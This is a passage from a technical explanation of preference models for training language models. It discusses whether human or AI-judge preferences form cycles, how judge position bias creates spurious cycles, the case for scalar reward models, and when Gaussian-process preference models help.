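None of these experiments measured how often people's own comparisons of responses form cycles. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that human preferences mix ranking and cycles, but common types of data can't test this. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle, and comparisons derived from overall ratings, as they often are with UltraFeedback, are transitive by construction.

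Munos and colleagues give an example of a cycle that arises from pooling the preferences of three groups of raters, like the earlier example with three admissions officers. When one group is slightly smaller than the others, a scalar reward ranks one response just ahead, and a policy that simply maximises the reward always gives that response. A policy trained with Nash learning gives each response about a third of the time. The contrast is weaker in practice, because the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also keeps a tiny difference in reward from having a large effect.

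If a cycle comes from pooling, a lottery may not be the best way to handle it. A lottery gives each group the response it favours only about a third of the time, whereas a system given the user's group could do so every time. Raheja and Pochhi describe a result that identifying the types of annotators in a mixed population requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices. Recording which annotator gave each answer would also help, provided that each one judges several related pairs.

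AI judges can create cycles when the order of the responses affects their choices. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good, but 60% of the time the judge picks whichever it reads first. If a researcher always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, each response will beat the one shown after it about 60% of the time, which forms a cycle. Collecting more data in the same orders won't remove the cycle, but showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results will.

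Munos and colleagues' results contain a similar small cycle. Their judge preferred ordinary RLHF to self-play in 51.1% of comparisons, self-play to a policy averaged over training in 51.2%, and the averaged policy to ordinary RLHF in 51.0%. Reliably distinguishing such margins from a tie would take about 10,000 comparisons per pair. The win rates also pool many prompts, so the cycle could appear even if the judge were transitive on each one. The best version of Nash-MD beat all 13 other policies, which fits the earlier finding that every dataset of human comparisons of text-generating systems had an overall winner.

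A direct test would need at least three responses to the same prompt and, as with gambles, dozens of judgements per pair from the same person. That is expensive for long responses, and people may remember their earlier answers.

### The case for a single score

Many uses of a preference model need only a ranking. For example, a common method generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If one response beats all the others, a scalar model only has to rank it first. Errors in the preference strengths or in the order of the other responses don't change which response is returned.

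A scalar reward model also has to learn only one number for each response, while a general model has to learn several coordinates from the same comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, the general model's lead is small or absent, which suggests that its extra flexibility helps little on current benchmarks. The leading language models are much larger, and these experiments don't show what happens at that scale.

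Even methods built on general preferences often reduce each response to one number before they update the language model. General Preference Reinforcement Learning uses its weighted total, and Zhang and colleagues use a response's average score against other samples. Unlike an ordinary reward, this number depends on what the language model currently produces, so it changes during training. This is why B overtook C in the worked example.

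A fixed reward lets developers compare scores from different stages of training, but it depends on which responses the raters saw, as the survey example showed for rankings in general. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise model is much less sensitive to this, because with enough data it learns the preference probability for each pair. With little data, it can still be wrong about pairs unlike those in its training set.

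### Where Gaussian processes still help

Exact GP methods are poorly suited to datasets of this size. A GPGP's covariance matrix would have 6.4 billion entries for 80,000 distinct pairs, but only 250,000 for 500 comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. A GP is therefore better suited to learning the preferences of one person or a small group, or to a specialised task in which each judgement is expensive. It can use a language model's vectors to represent the responses, so it doesn't have to learn from text alone.

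Unlike a standard reward model, a GP also provides an uncertainty estimate that can guide which question to ask next, but the type of GP affects which pairs are uncertain. Suppose a person has clearly preferred A to B and B to C. Under a PGP, a preference for A over C is then nearly certain, so an algorithm that asks only about uncertain pairs would skip that comparison and never discover a cycle. Under a GPGP, if the responses are unrelated, the comparison remains uncertain enough to be worth asking about, even when the model includes a utility of moderate weight.
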